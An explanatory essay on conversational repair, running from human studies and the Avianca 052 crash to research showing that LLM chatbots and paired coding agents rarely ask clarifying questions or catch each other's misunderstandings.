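On Wednesday 8 April, one agent asks another to move a meeting to "next Friday". Some people would take that as the 10th and others as the 17th. The second agent asks, "Do you mean the 10th?" The first replies that it means the 17th, and the second confirms by writing "Friday 17 April". The agents had understood "next Friday" differently, and they corrected the misunderstanding in one short exchange.

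This is a repair, in which the parties notice and correct a misunderstanding during the exchange. Someone signals trouble, someone asks a question to locate it, the speaker corrects it, and the listener confirms the correction. One message can cover two of these steps, as "Do you mean the 10th?" does. A confirmation is only useful if it repeats the part that could go wrong. If the second agent had answered "OK" to the original message, it could still have entered the 10th.

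Some of the success that people credit to shared culture may come from repairing misunderstandings. When two colleagues turn up on the same day, an observer can't tell whether they understood each other at once or corrected a mistake along the way.

### Repair in twelve languages

In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) measured how often listeners signal a problem for the speaker to fix. They recorded informal conversations among family and friends in 12 languages from 8 language families, including English, Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation they found 2,053 cases, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

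In every language, people mostly used the same three kinds of request.

| Request | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Open | "Huh?" | The speaker repeats the message |
| Asks about one part | "Who?" | The speaker supplies or clarifies that part |
| Offers an interpretation | "She had a boy?" | The speaker confirms it |

Listeners tended to use the most specific request for clarification they could, although an open request such as "Huh?" would have taken less effort. They used open requests more often when noise had drowned out the speaker, and if the first request didn't solve the problem, the next was usually more specific. Repairs also took little effort, since the request and the answer together were about as long as the message they fixed.

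These people knew each other and spoke the same language, yet they rarely went five minutes without a repair. Some of the trouble came from noise or inattention, which shared culture would not prevent, but the count also leaves out misunderstandings that nobody noticed.

Repair works so similarly in unrelated languages that it is hard to credit to any one culture. Dutch and Lao speakers come from very different cultures, but both ask "Who?" when they miss a name. However, *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that users of the discussion site often began repairs that nobody completed. Agents also communicate in writing, and their partners may be busy when a question arrives, so their repairs may go unfinished too.

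### Fewer errors or more corrections

Let $e$ be the share of messages that a pair misunderstands at first, and $c$ the share of those errors that it catches and corrects. The share that stays wrong is

$$e(1-c)$$

A pair with little in common might misunderstand 20% of its messages but catch and repair three quarters of those misunderstandings, leaving 5% uncorrected. A pair with more in common might misunderstand only 10% but catch none, leaving all 10% uncorrected. If a task depends on ten messages and misunderstandings are independent, the first pair gets all ten right 60% of the time and the second 35%. The first pair does better as long as it repairs more than half of its misunderstandings.

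To achieve this, the first pair has to stop and repair 15 of every 100 messages. If each repair is as long as the original message, as in Dingemanse and colleagues' recordings, the pair exchanges about 15% more text. It would also spend time on false alarms, querying messages it had understood correctly.

In practice, $e$ and $c$ aren't independent. Shared knowledge can help a listener notice that something makes no sense, as when a builder hears an impossible measurement. But it can also make people too sure that they have understood, as Savitsky and colleagues found with friends and spouses, so that they don't check. More common ground could therefore raise or lower the number of errors that go unnoticed.

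Players in the matching games from earlier sections can't communicate, so they can't repair misunderstandings, and the games show what shared expectations achieve alone. Most work that companies want agents to do together allows messages, so the outcome also depends on $c$.

### "Priority" and "emergency"

On 25 January 1990, Avianca Flight 052 from Colombia ran out of fuel near New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. The official account is *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents.

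Because of bad weather and heavy traffic, controllers had already made the plane circle for more than an hour. At 20:44 they told the crew to expect a further delay. The first officer, who handled the radio, replied, "I think we need priority." When a controller asked how long the plane could wait, he said about five minutes. He then said they could no longer reach Boston, their alternate airport, because they would run out of fuel.

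A second controller was arranging a place for the plane at Kennedy Airport and missed part of that last message. He told the next control unit only that the plane could wait five more minutes. Both controllers took "priority" to mean that the crew wanted to leave the queue within five minutes, for Kennedy or for Boston. They cleared the plane to Kennedy almost immediately and believed they had met the request. The next unit then handled the plane routinely and had it fly a full circle to keep it clear of other traffic. In the cockpit, the flight engineer said, "They are giving us priority."

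The crew missed their first landing at 21:23. The captain told the first officer to declare an emergency, but the first officer told the tower that they would try again and were "running out of fuel". The tower answered, "Okay." The captain asked the first officer whether he had told them, and he said he had. Another controller then proposed sending the plane 15 miles away before turning it back towards the runway, and asked whether the crew had enough fuel for that. The first officer answered, "I guess so, thank you very much." The engines began to fail six minutes later.

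The controller's last question was close to an ideal request for repair, since it mentioned fuel and proposed a specific plan that the crew could reject. Until then, neither side had asked because both thought the matter was settled. The captain asked the first officer whether he had passed on the message, but not what words he had used. The two men shared a first language and an employer, yet they still didn't discover that the first officer had not done what the captain asked.

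The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to manage their fuel and to communicate an emergency before it ran out. It found that the first officer wrongly assumed controllers would treat a request for priority as an emergency. The controllers said they would have responded immediately to "emergency", "Mayday" or "pan, pan, pan". But Boeing's bulletins told crews with very low fuel to request "priority handling", and an Avianca captain testified that the airline's instructors had left Boeing's training believing that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same to controllers. The investigators also attributed much of the crew's failure to communicate to limited English and poor knowledge of standard terms.

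The board's majority listed a lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel as a contributing factor. Christopher Hart dissented, arguing that "Mayday" and "emergency" already existed and the pilots had failed to use them. Jim Burnett voted against the report because he thought it didn't adequately address the controllers' part in the accident.

None of the 24 findings mentions national culture. That explanation came later, most famously from Malcolm Gladwell, whose book *Outliers* (2008) connected the first officer's mild wording with Colombian attitudes to authority. He may have been partly right, but the investigators' evidence about training suggests a simpler reason for the wording. The two sides followed different conventions for "priority", and nobody noticed the difference in the 49 minutes between the first request and the crash.

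### How often models ask

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for repair in records of people using chatbots built on OpenAI's models. They compared these with conversations in which a person played the assistant. They used a language model to label each turn and checked a sample of the labels by hand.

| Share of turns | Chatbot conversations | Person playing the assistant |
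|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for or gives clarification | 2% | 2% |
| User asks for or gives clarification | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects the assistant's misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |

When Shaikh and colleagues say that models were three times less likely than people to clarify, they are comparing chatbots with the people using them. Human assistants clarified no more often than the models did. The larger difference is in the last row, where users corrected chatbots six times as often as they corrected people. The tasks also differed, so the chatbots may have had harder or vaguer requests.

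The models were much more likely to confirm that they had understood. Shaikh and colleagues found that the models often acknowledged a request or repeated part of it, which could give a false sense of understanding. In 45% of turns, the models also supplied more than the user had reasonably asked for. This can replace a clarifying question, because a long answer may cover several possible meanings of the request, but the user then has to find the part that answers what they meant.

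The researchers also built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 real requests on which a model should sometimes ask a question and sometimes just answer. Off-the-shelf models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 23%, below the 33% that random choice would give. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed, but took the right initiative in only about 2% of the other cases. Newer models may do better.

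The benchmark's standard for the right response is also debatable, because it comes from another model's forecast of how the user would continue. For example, the benchmark labels "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, though a list of common causes seems a good reply.

Two agents may not behave like a chatbot and its user. Developers may train a chatbot not to bother people with questions, whereas an agent can answer another agent's questions at any hour. But users did most of the correcting in these conversations, and two agents would have no user to correct them. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) raises the related concern that AI agents placed between people make undetected misunderstandings more likely by removing cues that repair depends on.

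### Two copies of a model on one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents working together directly. In each of 652 programming tasks, two agents built on the same model had to add different features to the same program. Each worked on its own copy of the code and could see only its own assignment, but they could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and tested both features. For comparison, they also had a single agent add both features. The success rates below come from their counts of completed tasks.

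| Model | One agent doing both | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

The two agents had the same pretraining and post-training, so a difference in background can't explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from the set-up, because a single agent never has to merge its work with changes it can't see. Khatua and colleagues didn't give these tasks to pairs of human programmers, so we don't know how much worse people would have done in pairs than alone.

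Messages did not raise the success rate. Averaged over the five models, pairs succeeded 17.1% of the time with messages and 17.6% without, although they spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. Messages did reduce the number of places where the agents' edits clashed, but the agents could agree on who would change which lines and still write code that didn't work together.

One pair of agents was extending a function that sorts items into groups. The first agent was adding a setting for whether "CA" and "ca" count as different, and the correct default was that they don't. The agents exchanged ten messages and more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. In one message, the second agent stated the opposite default. A one-line reply would have corrected the error, but the first agent never questioned it.

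Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures and identified their causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as though it hadn't. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

Ordinary conversation gives some protection against unanswered questions. *Repair* explains that a listener's request suspends whatever the speakers were doing until they have dealt with it. CooperBench agents had no such pause, so an agent could ask, "Which approach would you prefer?", get no reply, and go on writing code while its partner did the same.

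Failing to question things may be a wider problem among agents. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified records of agents working in groups and found 98 in which agents interpreted the task or its terms differently, and 156 in which they accepted weak reasoning or made poor use of strong evidence. Only 29 involved an agent that failed to pass on information clearly.

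### A newer model and a different game

The gap persists with stronger models. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents that received separate requests from different programmers. Some requests called for conflicting changes to the same code, though a careful solution could satisfy both. Others depended on a shared interface, which breaks if, for example, one agent writes a function that returns a list and the other writes code that expects a dictionary.

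Given both requests, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent succeeded in 62% of the first kind and 86% of the second. Two agents that didn't know about each other succeeded in 16% and 57%. Telling an agent that it had a partner didn't help significantly, and adding a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually wrote about the right things, but they read messages too late or not at all, or they agreed on a design and didn't follow it.

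Messages helped far more in a game that made agents talk before acting. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents bought materials from a common stock for their own private projects. If their combined orders for any material exceeded the stock, neither scored. Each agent could send up to five messages before ordering, and each pair played four rounds. When their goals conflicted most, pairs earned 63% of the best possible joint score with messages and 18% without. The agents may have made better use of messages than the programmers did because they couldn't order until the talking was over.

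After a round failed because of over-ordering, the next round produced a score 83% of the time. Given how often each pair over-ordered in each type of game, we would expect about 77% even if the agents had learned nothing from the failure, so the 83% is weak evidence of repair.

Yao and colleagues also paired models from different developers, and the results go against the argument from culture. When goals conflicted most, Claude Sonnet 4.5 paired with GPT-5 mini over-ordered in 11% of rounds, compared with 30% for two copies of Claude and 23% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. The researchers suggest that differences in behaviour help when both agents want the same materials, much as they help two cars at a narrow passage. The advantage of mixed pairs shrank in easier games, and a weaker model sometimes made its partner do worse.

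### Instructions and training

Instructions can make models ask more questions. Shaikh and colleagues used a forecasting model to spot requests likely to cause trouble, then added an instruction to ask for clarification or follow up. With this method, a small Llama model scored 54% on RIFTS, twice the best score of any model without it. The forecaster was trained on the same kind of data that defines the right answers, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

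The gains have been modest for pairs of agents. Khatua and colleagues rewrote their prompt several times, telling agents to share plans early, name exact lines and send a final summary. More agents then coordinated before starting work, and fewer edits clashed, but the researchers describe the improvement as marginal. The agents in all the CooperBench results above were given these instructions.

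The content of an agent's messages matters more than their volume. Pairs that began with a plan had clashing edits in 29% of cases, compared with 51% for the rest. Pairs whose edits clashed asked relatively more questions, probably because they were already in trouble. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) found that a vague warning of a conflict was about as useful to a coding agent as no warning. Like "Huh?", a vague warning signals trouble without locating it, but the agent that receives it may have nobody to ask what it meant. A planner that divided the work in advance did better in every scenario tested.

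A well-chosen question can save a lot of explaining. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) gives the example of one agent with an error code and another with the manual. If the first agent sends the code, the second can reply with the one entry the first needs. If the second has to write first, it must cover every code the first might have. The paper also distinguishes choosing what to send from using what arrives, and much of the trouble in the programming tests was in using what arrived.

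Developers could also train agents to judge when a question is worth asking. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) measures a question's value by how far the answer shifts an agent's estimate towards what the user wants. An agent split evenly between the 10th and the 17th would gain a lot by asking, while one already 98% sure of the right date would gain almost nothing. This method helps an agent that knows it is uncertain, but not an overconfident one. For the same reason, it would not have helped the Avianca crew, who thought the controllers had understood them.

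Final success rates don't measure how often agents catch such errors. To measure this, a researcher could plant a misunderstanding and count how often the agents discover it before acting. For example, two calendar agents could be given different definitions of "next Friday" before they enter a date. Comparing copies of one model with models from different developers would show whether a common background makes agents better at noticing a mismatch or less likely to look for one.
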